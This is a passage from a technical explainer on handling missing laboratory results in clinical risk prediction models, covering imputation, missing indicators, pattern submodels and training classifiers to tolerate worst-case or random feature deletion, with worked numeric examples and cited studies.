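Regression imputation treats its estimate as a measured value, even though A varies among patients with B = 0.5 and C = 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.74. Multiple imputation accounts for this variation by drawing several plausible values of A and averaging the resulting risks. The table uses the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the distribution of A instead of random draws.

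| Possible value of A | Risk |
|---|---|
| −0.58 | 0.10 |
| −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 1.33 | 0.84 |

The average risk is 0.45, slightly higher than regression imputation gave. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) works out when the two answers differ. Inserting the expected value is exactly right for a linear function but not for most others. The error is small if the function is nearly straight around the patient's value, or if the other tests nearly determine the missing one. This patient is near the middle of the risk curve, where it is almost straight. A patient with B = −0.5 and C = −0.5 is where the curve bends, and regression imputation gives a risk of 0.02 instead of the correct 0.05.

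The range from 0.10 to 0.84 may be more useful to the doctor than the average, since it shows how much measuring A could change the prediction. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a paper on hospital patients with COVID-19, proposes reporting such a range with the average.

The patient's real value of A, 1.5, is above every value in the table. Only about 6% of patients with the same B and C have an A that high. Because imputation describes patients who share the available results, only the test itself can show that this patient's A is unusually high.

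### Multiple imputation for a single new patient

Multiple imputation as used in research doesn't transfer directly to the bedside, partly because it uses the diagnosis, which isn't yet known there. When analysts draw imputed values at random, they have to include the outcome (here, the diagnosis) in the imputation model, and leaving it out was one of the faults in the first version of QRISK. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the outcome should be left out of regression imputation, because including it biases the results.

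A new patient has no recorded diagnosis, which is the outcome a diagnostic classifier predicts. According to Mi and colleagues, the standard procedure is to add the patient's record to the development data and rerun the whole analysis. The software first imputes the diagnosis, uses it to impute the missing test results, and then uses those results to predict the diagnosis.

Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume found in simulations that including the outcome in imputation gave nearly unbiased weights in the fitted model, but worse imputed values for new patients and larger errors in the final predictions. They mention that developers could include the outcome when fitting the model and leave it out for new patients, but they don't present results for that combination.

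Rerunning the analysis also requires the development data, and a hospital that installs a published model may get only the fitted weights. Even if the data are available, someone has to store the patients' records securely wherever the model runs. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) found that adding each new patient to the training data was computationally infeasible with their 50,187 rows of intensive care records. They used mice, an imputation package for the programming language R, which can impute a single new case but refits part of the model on every call. They considered this too slow for real-time use.

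### Imputing in real time

Real-time imputation avoids the rerun. The developers build the imputation models once, freeze them, and deliver them with the classifier. When a patient arrives, the software checks which results are present, picks the matching imputation model, fills in each missing result with one estimate or several draws, and calculates the risk.

*Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* describes an early system of this kind for surgical patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht. Age, sex, the use of inhaled anaesthetic and whether the patient was an outpatient were always available when the software calculated the risk. Other predictors could be missing, so the developers prepared a set of imputation models to estimate them.

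Kappen and colleagues recommend real-time imputation over dropping the predictor or inserting its average. They add that the imputation models can use information that the classifier doesn't. For example, a sodium reading from a bedside machine could help estimate a missing sodium result from the main laboratory, even if the classifier has no input for the bedside reading.

Researchers disagree about how well frozen imputation models work. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume tried a one-step version based on an already fitted multiple imputation and say that it didn't perform well. Mi and colleagues cite simulations in which regression imputation without the outcome matched multiple imputation on discrimination, accuracy and calibration. Both could be right, because the first method froze a procedure designed around the outcome, while the second used an equation that never included it. For a single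 new patient, regression imputation is easier to defend because it needs no development data and gives the same answer each time.

Software has also been an obstacle, since most imputation packages don't let users save a fitted model and apply it to new patients. *missForestPredict* introduces a package intended for that purpose and gives the example of a measuring device that fails to record or transmit its data.

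### Giving the model the fact of absence

All the methods so far try to estimate what the laboratory would have found. Another option is to tell the model that the result is missing. A missing indicator is an extra input, M, that equals 1 if A is absent and 0 otherwise. The software still fills A with the average, and the model becomes:

log-odds = −2 + 2A + B + C + d × M

The training data determine the weight d. In the three-test example, if the other weights don't change, d is about 0.7. The patient's log-odds are then −2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7 = −0.3, and the risk is 0.43. The hospital has to store only one average and one extra weight per test.

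Here the indicator helps even though A is missing completely at random. Filling every gap with the average removes the variation in A, and because the risk curve bends, the average predicted risk is too low. The indicator adds the shortfall back. If doctors had skipped A in patients who looked well, d would be lower and could be negative, so d can also reflect informative missingness.

An indicator on its own shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every patient missing that result. It can't make the model rely more on B and C when A is absent, though that would be sensible because B and C then have to stand in for A. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume add terms that multiply each indicator by each test, so the weights can change with the pattern of missing results. Catoire and colleagues blamed the lack of such terms for the poor results of their indicator model in Bordeaux.

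Statisticians have often criticised indicators because combining them with a constant such as zero biases the estimated effects of the other variables. That bias matters to a researcher studying how strongly cholesterol affects heart disease, but much less to a hospital that only needs the predicted risk. The more serious objection for prediction, which Groenwold's simulation illustrated, is that an indicator can mislead when doctors change their habits. Digitale and colleagues left indicators out of their comparison for this reason.

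Models built from decision trees can use the fact that a result is missing without a separate indicator. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of splits, such as whether A is above or below 1, and predicts a risk for each final group. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) describes how XGBoost, a popular program that combines many small trees, handles patients with no value for A. During training, XGBoost tries placing them with the patients below the split, with those above it, or in their own group, and keeps the option that gives the smallest error.

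Suppose 15% of the training patients below the split are ill, compared with 70% of those above it and 30% of those without a result. The rate for patients without a result is closer to the lower group's, so the tree puts them there, and later splits on B and C can separate those more likely to be ill. The program stores this choice as part of the tree. This method requires no assumption about why results were missing in the training data, but its predictions for new patients are reliable only if missing results are still related to illness in the same way.

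### A separate model for each pattern

Pattern submodels avoid filling gaps altogether. In Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume's method, the developers sort the training patients by which results they have and fit a separate model to each group, using only that group's available tests. At the bedside, the software looks up the model for the new patient's pattern. For patients who lack only A, the three-test submodel is roughly:

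log-odds = −1.5 + 1.3B + 1.3C

This gives the patient a risk of 0.45. The weights on B and C are larger than in the full model, where each was 1, because both tests now carry part of the evidence that A would have provided.

When each pattern of missing results has its own submodel, the total expected error is the sum, over all patterns, of the share of patients with that pattern multiplied by the error among them. Each submodel affects only its own term, so minimising the error within each pattern minimises the total. This works for squared error and for simple counts of wrong classifications, but not for the AUC, which also depends on how patients with different patterns rank against each other.

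The argument requires no assumption about why results are missing, but each group must be large enough to fit a model. With p tests, there are up to 2^p patterns of present and absent results. Ten tests allow 1,024 patterns and twenty allow more than a million. Most never occur, since doctors order tests in groups and some results are almost always available. The main difficulty is therefore usually fitting models for the rare patterns, which may have only a handful of patients each, rather than storing the models.

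Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume's rule of thumb is to fit a pattern submodel only if the group has at least twice as many patients as there are predictors. For smaller groups, they use complete-case submodels. If A is missing, the developers fit a model on B and C using every patient who has both, including those who also have A. This provides more data but assumes that patients who lack A are otherwise like the rest. In the hospital where doctors tested 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, a pattern submodel gives untested patients their own rate of illness, 2.7%, while a complete-case submodel gives them the rate among all patients, 10%.

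A test of the method used data from SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients. The models predicted a physiology score from ten measurements in 9,103 people, of whom 3,842 had complete data. Albumin was missing for 3,370 patients, bilirubin for 2,599 and the blood oxygen measurement for 2,323. Only 23 of the 1,024 possible patterns of missing and available measurements occurred.

On the real data, pattern submodels, complete-case submodels, and multiple imputation with and without indicators performed about equally well. The researchers then made missingness strongly informative by adding 25 points to the score of every patient whose oxygen measurement was missing. Pattern submodels and multiple imputation with indicators then had about 50% less error than multiple imputation without indicators, and about 40% less than complete-case submodels. This confirms that pattern submodels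 can exploit missingness when it is strongly informative, though the large gain came from an effect the researchers added themselves.

### Sharing weights between patterns

Fitting each submodel alone wastes data, because a test usually means much the same thing in every group. Stempfle, Panahi and Johansson (2022), in *Sharing Pattern Submodels for Prediction with Missing Values*, illustrate this with three clinics that each measure slightly different things. A single model for all three may suit none of them, while three separate models each learn from only part of the patients. Their compromise gives each pattern the following weights:

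weights for a pattern = shared weights + adjustments for that pattern

The software fits the shared weights and the adjustments together, with a penalty proportional to the total size of the adjustments. The penalty sets many adjustments to exactly zero and is heavier for patterns with fewer patients. A rare pattern therefore stays close to the shared weights unless its patients' data provide strong evidence against them. With an extremely large penalty, the method becomes a single model that replaces missing results with zeros, apart from a separate baseline for each pattern. Without a penalty, nothing forces the patterns to share weights.

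Stempfle and colleagues derive the exact best adjustments to the weights when a numerical outcome depends linearly on normally distributed tests. The weight on each available test changes by the missing test's weight times the available test's coefficient in a regression that predicts the missing test. If the three-test score were itself the outcome, losing A would add 0.375 × 2 = 0.75 to the weights on B and C, raising each from 1 to 1.75. Regression imputation gives the same weights, because substituting 0.375 × (B + C) for A turns the score into −2 + 1.75B + 1.75C. A test's weight needs no adjustment if the test is unrelated to the missing tests once the other results are known.

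They also prove that, with enough data, the method finds the true shared weights and adjustments if, for each test, most of the patterns containing it need no adjustment. The three-test score doesn't meet this condition. B appears in four patterns, and its weight has to change in all of them except the complete panel, because all three tests are correlated. The combined weights would still approach the best linear ones as the data grew, but the division into shared and adjusted parts, which matters mainly to people who want to inspect the model, might not be the true one.

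Sharing also works in some cases where imputation can't. Suppose one clinic measures A and B and another measures B and C. No patient has both A and C, so a model can't learn from the data how to estimate A from B and C together, but it can still learn how each clinic's tests relate to the disease. Stempfle and colleagues report that their method compared well with other approaches on real and simulated data, but it is limited to linear models.

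### A hospital with 16 patterns

*Prediction modeling from an EHR-derived allostatic load index with informatively missing biomarkers* (Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich, 2026) is a case study of what can happen when submodels have too few patients. It uses records from 707 patients in North Carolina, of whom 117 (17%) were hospitalized during the study, and tries to predict hospitalization from age, sex and ten measurements that together indicate long-term stress on the body.

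Doctors had ordered some of these tests for almost no patients. Creatinine clearance was missing for 706 patients, and C-reactive protein and homocysteine were each missing for 701. Glycated haemoglobin was missing for 57% of patients. Cholesterol and triglycerides come from one blood test, so they were missing for the same 206 patients. Across the ten measurements, there were 16 patterns of missing results, with between 1 and 243 patients in each.

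The usual stress score counts unhealthy results, so a missing result has the same effect as a healthy one. Weavil and colleagues compared several corrections for this against methods that entered each measurement separately, including pattern submodels. They evaluated each model on the patients used to fit it. Where possible, they also used five-fold cross-validation, fitting the model five times, each time on a different four fifths of the patients, and testing it on the rest.

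| Model | AUC, same patients | AUC, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|
| Summary scores, logistic regression | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.61 |
| Pattern submodels, logistic regression | 0.72 (the highest) | The lowest |
| Pattern submodels, random forest | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The pattern submodels lost their advantage under cross-validation, and their calibration was even worse than expected from their AUCs. The calibration slope measures how closely real risk rises with predicted risk, and should be 1. For the random forest submodels, it was 1.04 on the patients used for fitting but −0.01 under cross-validation, so predicted risk had almost no relation to who went into hospital. The logistic regression submodels also had a cross-validated slope of about 0.

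The 117 hospitalised patients were spread over 16 patterns of missing results, so each submodel had an average of about seven patients to learn from. Weavil and colleagues used Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume's fallback for rare patterns, but it wasn't enough. They suggest sharing information between patterns, which is also the idea behind shared weights.

The study doesn't show that another method solves the problem. Weavil and colleagues describe Brier scores of 0.12 to 0.15 as good overall accuracy, but predicting a 17% risk for every patient would score about 0.14. None of the models predicted hospitalisation well, so any treatment of missing results had little performance to preserve. The models also predicted a hospital stay rather than a diagnosis.

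### Why almost any filling can work in theory

Le Morvan and colleagues prove that when a sufficiently flexible model is trained on data with the gaps filled in, its predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of training patients grows. This holds for almost any imputation rule, even filling gaps with a constant, and for every missingness mechanism, including results missing not at random.

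The proof treats each patient with a complete panel as a point in three-dimensional space, with A, B and C as coordinates. If the software fills a missing A with 0, all the patients who lack only A lie on the plane where A = 0. A measured result is almost never exactly 0, so a point's position shows which results were missing. A flexible model can learn one rule for the plane and another for the space around it. In effect, it learns the pattern submodels from the filled values alone.

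In the three-test score, the correct risk for a patient with B = 0.5, C = 0.5 and a measured A of 0.001 is 0.27. If A is missing for a patient with the same B and C, the filled value is 0 and the correct risk is 0.45. The model's risk estimate therefore has to jump from 0.27 to 0.45 at exactly A = 0 and drop straight back on the other side. Logistic regression can't do that, and a flexible model may need a huge number of patients to learn it.

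More accurate imputation doesn't remove the difficulty. Le Morvan and colleagues show that even when each missing result is replaced by its exact expected value, the best prediction function generally still has jumps. If missing results are filled with a constant instead, even a simple linear outcome requires a separate linear rule for each of the 2^p patterns of missingness among p tests. A large panel therefore leaves too few patients per pattern, as it does with pattern submodels. Le Morvan and colleagues propose training the imputation and the prediction together using NeuMiss, a neural network designed for missing values. This gave the best results in their simulations.

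The theorem depends on two further conditions. First, it assumes that results vary continuously, but laboratories round them. If the average haemoglobin is 13.8 g/dL, many patients will have a measured value of exactly 13.8, and the model can't distinguish them from patients whose missing result was filled in with the average. Adding a missing indicator lets the model tell them apart. Second, the theorem assumes that new patients' results go missing in the same way as in training. The flexible model learns the pattern-based risk, so a missingness shift can make it wrong however many patients it was trained on.

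### How much a better estimate helps in practice

Le Morvan and Varoquaux tested how much imputation quality matters on datasets of ordinary size. They took 19 datasets with a numerical outcome and deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. They chose random deletion because it suits imputation best, so any benefit they measured should be close to the most that better imputation can offer. They combined four imputation methods with three prediction models, with and without indicators marking which values were missing, and also ran two of the models on the data with the gaps left in.

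More accurate imputation tended to improve predictions, but the gain was larger for a basic neural network and barely noticeable for XGBoost, which predicted best overall. Indicators reduced the gain further. XGBoost with indicators and the most elaborate imputation method, which estimates each missing value with a set of decision trees, beat all the other combinations on only 4 of the 19 datasets. Results usually differed more between datasets than between methods.

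Missingness indicators improved predictions even though the deletions were random and carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux cite a proof that the best linear model gives indicators no weight in this situation. Flexible models can still benefit, probably because an indicator marks which values were filled in, so the model doesn't have to learn to detect them.

Digitale and colleagues compared ways to fill in missing values in clinical records, using data from 886 patients at one hospital. Their models predicted whether children in intensive care would come off a ventilator successfully. They built a complete dataset and deleted values from it under five mechanisms and at three rates, producing 300 incomplete versions. They tested filling in averages, several forms of multiple imputation, and carrying forward the patient's last recorded value, which requires only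 the patient's own history.

Carrying the last value forward estimated the missing values most accurately and generally gave the best predictions. Filling gaps with the average gave the least accurate estimates, but its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) came close to the best method's with a tree-based model, though not with a linear one. This fits the theory, since trees, unlike linear models, can learn to treat a repeated constant as a sign that a value is missing. The number of missing values mattered more than the reason they were missing.

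Two features of the data favour carrying values forward. First, the researchers had filled the original gaps mainly by drawing a straight line between neighbouring measurements or copying the nearest one, which probably made successive values more alike than they really were. This method was still the most accurate at recovering values when the researchers checked only those that staff had measured. Second, intensive care staff repeat measurements every few hours, whereas a patient at a first clinic visit may have no earlier result to carry forward. Neither balanced accuracy nor the AUC measures whether the predicted risks were accurate.

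### What the training records allow

The choice of method also depends on whether the training data contain gaps. In Dekel and colleagues' example, every training patient had every test, which rules out several methods.

| Method | Stored with the model | Can developers fit it on complete panels alone? | Risk without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average filling | One average per test | Yes | 0.27 |
| Regression imputation | Equations, or averages and covariances | Yes | 0.44 |
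| Real-time multiple imputation | Imputation models that also give the spread | Yes | 0.45 |
| Average filling with indicators | One average and one extra weight per test | No | 0.43 |
| Pattern submodels | One model per pattern | No | 0.45 |
| Complete-case submodels | One model per pattern | Yes | 0.45 |
| Trees that use absence | A placement rule at each split | No | Depends on the tree |

If every training patient has a result for A, the missing-result indicator is always 0 and the data can't determine its weight. A decision tree likewise can't learn where to send patients whose result is missing. Developers can delete results at random to create training examples, but the model then learns that a missing result is uninformative.

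Developers can also make the classifier depend less on tests that often go missing, as in the 2025 paper *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*. At the extreme, they could drop A from the three-test score and use −1.5 + 1.3B + 1.3C for everyone. A broken analyser for A would then not affect anyone's predicted risk, but the patient with a measured A of 1.5 would get 0.45 instead of 0.88 even when the analyser works.

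## Can a classifier be trained to tolerate the loss of any few tests?

Instead of dropping a test that often goes missing, developers can keep the whole panel and spread the weight among its tests.

Suppose a panel has four tests, and each reads +1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one. The classifier multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and predicts illness if the score is above zero. The weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both give an ill patient a score of 4. If one result is missing and the software replaces it with zero, the score can fall to 0 with the first set of weights but only to 3 with the second.

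Both sets of weights make the same predictions on complete panels, so accuracy on complete training data does not favor the second set. Worst-case training favors it because it fits the weights as if an adversary had already deleted the most useful results from each training patient's panel.

### A game against the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006) described an early version of this idea in *Nightmare at Test Time*. Their examples are a spam filter that relies on a topical word such as "hurricane", which soon stops appearing in spam, and a face recognition camera whose pixels fail one by one. They considered training on random deletions but noted that features may not disappear at random. Preparing for the worst case let them avoid assuming anything about how features disappear.

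Write y = +1 for an ill patient and y = −1 for a healthy one. The contribution of test j is y × w_j × x_j, where w_j is the test's weight and x_j is the patient's result. A positive contribution pushes the score towards the correct answer. If the adversary may delete K results from each patient, the most damaging choice is the K largest contributions. Write s for their sum. The training loss for that patient is then:

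loss = max(0, 1 − y × score + s)

Without s, this is the hinge loss used to train a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier trained to score each patient on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1. In the four-test example with K = 1, the weights (4, 0, 0, 0) give a loss of 1 − 4 + 4 = 1. The weights (1, 1, 1, 1) give 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, which is negative, so the loss is zero.

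The robust version takes more computing. An ordinary SVM trained on 500 patients with 20 tests each has about 520 unknowns. The robust version has on the order of 10,000, because it needs a separate variable for each test in each patient. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for about a thousand training examples with a thousand features each.

They tested it on small training sets. In a simulation with 20 features, they deleted the most informative feature from more and more test cases. The SVM's error rose, while the robust classifier's stayed roughly constant. They also trained both methods to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using 50 images of each digit. When they then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random, the robust classifier's error rose less than the SVM's.

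The best value of K was smaller than the number of deleted pixels. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, it was 25, because 25 deletions chosen by an adversary do more damage than 50 random ones. Developers who set K to the usual number of missing tests may therefore overprotect the classifier if real losses are milder than an adversary's.

### How much the adversary may delete

Dekel and colleagues let some deletions use up more of the adversary's noise budget, N, than others. Each feature j has a value v_j, and the adversary may delete any set of features whose values total at most N. The worst-case risk is the probability that at least one allowed deletion makes the classifier's yes-or-no prediction wrong for a new patient.

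Suppose an ill patient has results A = 1.5, B = 0.5 and C = 0.5 in the three-test score, −2 + 2A + B + C. Suppose also that test A is assigned a value of 2 and the other two tests a value of 1 each.

| Noise budget | Worst allowed deletion | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 | Ill |
| 1 | B or C | 1.5 | Ill |
| 2 | A | −1 | Healthy (wrong) |

With a budget of 2, this patient counts towards the worst-case risk, even if A is never missing in practice.

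In their main experiments, Dekel and colleagues gave each feature a value based on how much information its best single cut-off gives about the correct answer. When they gave all features equal values on one set of handwritten digits, even a small budget let the adversary ruin every classifier they tried. In the 2008 version, they suggest that the value could also be the price of a medical test.

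Both choices make important or expensive tests harder for the adversary to delete. That suits a camera whose makers can install more reliable sensors for the central pixels. In a US hospital, however, the results of expensive tests may be the most likely to go missing, because insurers mostly require prior authorisation for expensive services. A developer could instead give a low value to tests that often go missing and a high value to tests that the hospital almost always has.

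### Why a cap on each weight spreads the evidence

Most training methods penalise large weights, and the form of the penalty affects how well the classifier tolerates deletions. Suppose an ill patient has a result of +3 on test 1 and +1 on each of the other three tests. The table shows the weights that give a score of 4 with the smallest penalty.

| What the method penalises | Weights | Score, complete panel | Score without test 1 |
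|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights' sizes (L1) | 1.33, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of their squares (L2) | 1, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4 | 1 |
| Size of the largest weight (L∞) | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 4 | 2 |

An L1 penalty tends to produce a classifier that uses only a few tests, which is convenient for doctors but makes the classifier more vulnerable if one of those tests is missing. Standard SVMs use an L2 penalty, as do Globerson and Roweis. Dekel and colleagues cap the size of every weight at C, which limits how much the classifier can rely on any one test.

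### From millions of conditions to thousands

Dekel and colleagues' first algorithm is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a weighted sum subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. For each training patient and each allowed deletion, it requires:

y × (score from the remaining results) ≥ (value of the remaining results) / P − ξ

Here P is the total value of the panel minus N, so it is the least value the adversary must leave in place. The shortfall, ξ, is how far the patient's score falls below the required score, and it can't be negative. The program finds the weights that minimise the average shortfall.

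In the four-test example, with every value equal to 1 and N = 1, P is 3. The required score is 4/3 on a complete panel and 1 after one deletion. A weight of 1/3 on each test meets both requirements exactly. A weight of 4/3 on the first test and 0 on the others meets the first requirement, but deleting the first test reduces the score to 0, so the shortfall is 1. Any patient who would be misclassified after an allowed deletion has a shortfall of at least 1, so the average shortfall is at least the share of such patients.

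The difficulty is the number of conditions. With 20 tests of value 1 and a budget of 5, each patient has 21,700 allowed deletions, including deleting nothing. With 1,000 patients, there are 21.7 million conditions.

Dekel and colleagues reduce this number in three steps:

1. For each patient, they check only the worst deletion, because if the patient meets that condition, the patient meets all the others. Finding the worst deletion is a small optimisation problem of its own.
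2. They let the adversary delete a fraction of a test, which turns the small problem into a linear program.
3. They replace that program with its dual. The original program looks for the lowest score the adversary can cause, while the dual looks for the highest floor that the adversary can't get below. By a standard theorem, the two answers are equal.

The third step helps because the training program no longer has to check every deletion. It only has to find one floor that is high enough, and it can search for the floor and the weights at the same time. For patient i, the conditions become:

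P × λ_i − (sum of α_ij over all tests) + y_i × b ≥ −ξ_i

y_i × w_j × x_ij − v_j / P ≥ λ_i × v_j − α_ij, for each test j

Here b is the constant in the score. The new variable λ_i is a multiplier on the value that the adversary has to leave in place. The variables α_ij account for the adversary being unable to leave a test in place more than once. λ_i and every α_ij must be zero or greater.

For m patients and n tests, the numbers of variables and conditions now grow in proportion to m × n. With 1,000 patients and 20 tests, the problem has about 22,000 variables, whereas the earlier version had about 22 million conditions.

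The smaller program gives the same answer as the original when every feature value is 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number. Otherwise, the adversary may do more damage by deleting a fraction of a test. In the three-test example with a budget of 1, the adversary could lower the score from 2 to 0.5 by deleting half of A, whereas deleting B or C would lower it only to 1.5. The smaller program therefore protects against somewhat more damage than the budget allows. Its minimum average shortfall exceeds the original program's by at most C if the developers have scaled each patient's results to a total length of at most 1.

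### Learning from one patient at a time

The linear program is still large. A custom solver takes time proportional to the number of patients and to the square of the number of features, and the largest experiment needed a server with 16 GB of memory. Dekel and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm based on the Perceptron, a simple learning method from 1958.

The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and takes the training patients one at a time. For each patient, it deletes the allowed set of results that causes the greatest loss. If the loss is above zero, it moves the weights of the remaining tests a small step towards the correct answer, then reduces any weight larger than C to C. The final classifier uses the average of all the sets of weights from training.

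This version needs to hold only one patient's results in memory at a time. Dekel and colleagues consider it the more practical choice. In their experiments, it seemed to perform better than the linear program when features were corrupted but worse when they were missing.

### What the experiments found

Dekel and colleagues' simplest experiment used 1,000 simulated cases with 20 ordinary features. They flipped a fifth of the correct answers to add noise, then added two features that were exact copies of the resulting answer. A medical equivalent would be two assays that each identify a disease perfectly. When they removed one copy from the test cases, neither an SVM nor the linear program made any errors. When they removed both copies, the SVM's error rate rose to 0.477, close to chance, while the linear program's was 0.22, only slightly above the best possible rate.

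The experiment shows what spreading the weight can do, but Dekel and colleagues gave the linear program a value of 10 for each copy and a budget of 20, which prepared the classifier for the loss of exactly those two features. A hospital wouldn't usually know in advance which tests it would lose.

Dekel and colleagues used only one medical dataset, which describes cell nuclei from 569 breast tumours, 212 malignant and 357 benign, with 10 features each. When the adversary deleted features, both of their algorithms and Globerson and Roweis's method did about equally well, and all three did better than the SVM. When the adversary replaced features with random noise, the methods did not differ significantly. On images of handwritten digits, which have hundreds of overlapping features, Dekel and colleagues' algorithms beat the SVM and Globerson and Roweis's method under both deletion and corruption.

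Their theorem on corruption helps to explain why the tumour data were difficult. It assumes that every feature lies between −1 and 1 with an average of zero, and that the random replacements do too. To keep the added risk of error below ε, the results that remain must produce a margin of at least:

C × √(2N × ln(1/ε))

With C = 1, a budget of four features and ε = 0.05, the required margin is 4.9. If the panel has 10 features, the remaining six can produce a score of at most 6, so they would have to agree almost perfectly. With 100 features, the remaining 96 could reach the same margin even if many of them favored the wrong class. The guarantee is therefore more useful for images than for a typical set of blood tests.

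### Does protection against an adversary cover milder losses?

Dekel and colleagues claim that such a classifier will also handle milder losses. They are right for yes-or-no predictions and deletions within the budget. The worst-case risk counts a patient as misclassified if at least one allowed deletion would cause an error. In a real hospital, only one of those deletions occurs for each patient, so the error rate can't be higher than the worst-case risk.

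The limit on the error rate holds regardless of why results are missing, so developers don't need to know the reason. It applies even when results are missing not at random, for example because a doctor skips tests for patients who look well or a laboratory withholds extreme readings. Most methods for filling gaps can't offer a limit that holds whatever the reason.

The limit can be loose, however, because developers have to estimate the worst-case risk from a limited number of patients. Suppose there are 569 training patients and 10 features, each of value 1, with a budget of 2 and a maximum weight of 1, and 5% of the patients fail to reach a margin of 1 under the worst deletion. By Dekel and colleagues' formula, developers can then be 95% confident only that the worst-case risk for new patients is below about 18%.

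The claim also fails when the losses exceed the budget. Suppose three of the four tests read +1 for an ill patient and the fourth wrongly reads −1. If each test has a weight of 1, the score is 2. Losing one correct result leaves a score of 1, which still classifies the patient correctly, but losing two leaves 0, which counts as an error. A single coverage denial or cancelled order can remove several results, so a budget of one test may not cover even one such event.

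The error rate is at most the worst-case risk plus the share of patients who lose more tests than the budget allows, so a few patients over the budget can add only a little to it. If the worst-case risk is 8% and 3% of patients exceed the budget, the error rate can't be above 11%. If an insurer's new rule puts half the patients over the budget, the limit rises to 58%, which is too high to be useful.

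A change in the patient population breaks the guarantee even if no test is missing. For example, a classifier that labels every patient healthy tolerates any deletion. If 10% of patients in the training data are ill, its worst-case error rate is 10%, which may look acceptable. In a clinic where 40% are ill, its error rate is 40%. It misses every ill patient in both populations, so the overall error rate is a poor measure for a rare disease.

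Diluting a blood sample causes a different problem, because it can push several results in the same direction. If dilution lowers each of the four readings from 1 to −0.2, the score falls from 4 to −0.8 whether the weights are (1, 1, 1, 1) or (4, 0, 0, 0), so spreading the weight gives no protection. Spreading the weight does help against independent random errors, because they partly cancel. If each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the score has a standard deviation of 2 with equal weights and 4 with all the weight on one test.

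Worst-case training also does not guarantee calibration. With weights of (1, 1, 1, 1), a patient with three positive results and one negative has a score of 2, as does a patient with two positive results and two missing. Their true risks may differ, but any formula that calculates risk from the score alone gives both patients the same estimate.

### What the protection can cost

Worst-case training can reduce accuracy for patients who have every result. Suppose test 1 is right for 95% of patients, tests 2 and 3 are each right for 75%, and their errors are independent. The best rule for a complete panel is to follow test 1 and ignore the others. The table compares this rule with one that weights all three tests equally. A coin toss settles any score of zero.

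| Classifier | Accuracy, complete panel | Accuracy without test 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on test 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Equal weights | 91.9% | 75% |

If only test 1 goes missing, equal weights are more accurate overall when it is missing for more than about 11% of patients. Below that rate, they lose more accuracy when test 1 is present than they gain when it is missing.

A classifier whose input shows which results are missing can avoid this loss of accuracy. It can follow test 1 when that result is present, with 95% accuracy, and switch to a submodel for tests 2 and 3 when it is missing, with 75% accuracy. As the previous section explained, developers can fit such complete-case submodels even if every training patient had every test. Worst-case training produces one set of weights for all patients, so the resulting classifier can't switch in this way.

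Training a classifier to tolerate lost tests is easier to justify when the software can't detect the fault, as with a corrupted result, because nothing then triggers a switch to another model. It may also be worthwhile when developers doubt that patients without test 1 are otherwise like the rest, as a complete-case submodel assumes.

Training a classifier to tolerate missing tests doesn't always make it less accurate on complete panels. On a public collection of emails, Globerson and Roweis found that their robust spam filter beat an SVM even with no words deleted. They trained both on only 50 emails and suggest that the SVM may have overfitted this small sample, or that the emails changed over time. Spreading the weight across more words could help with both problems.

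### Training for average losses

Developers can also train a classifier to do well on average when results are missing, rather than in the worst case. The simplest way is to make many copies of each training patient's record, delete results at random from each copy, and train on all the copies. *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2013) showed how to get the effect of infinitely many copies without creating any.

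Suppose test j goes missing with probability q_j, independently of the other tests. If the classifier minimises squared error, its average error for one patient over all possible deletions is:

(average score − y)² + sum of w_j² × q_j × (1 − q_j) × x_j²

The second part penalises relying heavily on a test that is often missing. In the four-test example, with each result missing a quarter of the time, this penalty is 3 for the weights (4, 0, 0, 0) but only 0.75 for (1, 1, 1, 1). Random deletion therefore also favours spreading the weight, though less strictly than an adversary does.

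When half of the pixels in handwritten digits were deleted at random, classifiers trained this way made 40% to 60% fewer errors than the same classifiers trained normally. The logistic version also beat Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method at every level of deletion. Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude from this that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst case.

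However, their experiment favoured that conclusion. They deleted pixels from the test images independently and at random, exactly as their training assumed, and tuned each method on images with the same share of deletions. The ranking might have been reversed if an adversary had chosen what to delete, or if an insurer had refused to pay for the most informative test.

The method is practical for hospitals because developers can set a separate deletion rate for each test. The 2013 paper suggests basing these rates on how reliable each sensor is. A hospital could base them on its own records of how often each result is missing, even if every training patient has a complete panel. But the method assumes that results go missing independently. If four results are each missing 10% of the time, independent deletion removes all four from one panel in 10,000. If the four belong to the same order and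 always go missing together, they are all missing from one panel in 10.

### SHIFT and the 175 missing genes

Researchers also use random deletion with neural networks, where they usually call it masking. Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026) tested it severely with *SHIFT*, a model for prognosis rather than diagnosis, which predicts how long cancer patients will survive. Hospitals often test tumours for different sets of genes, so a model trained at one hospital may lack most of its features at another.

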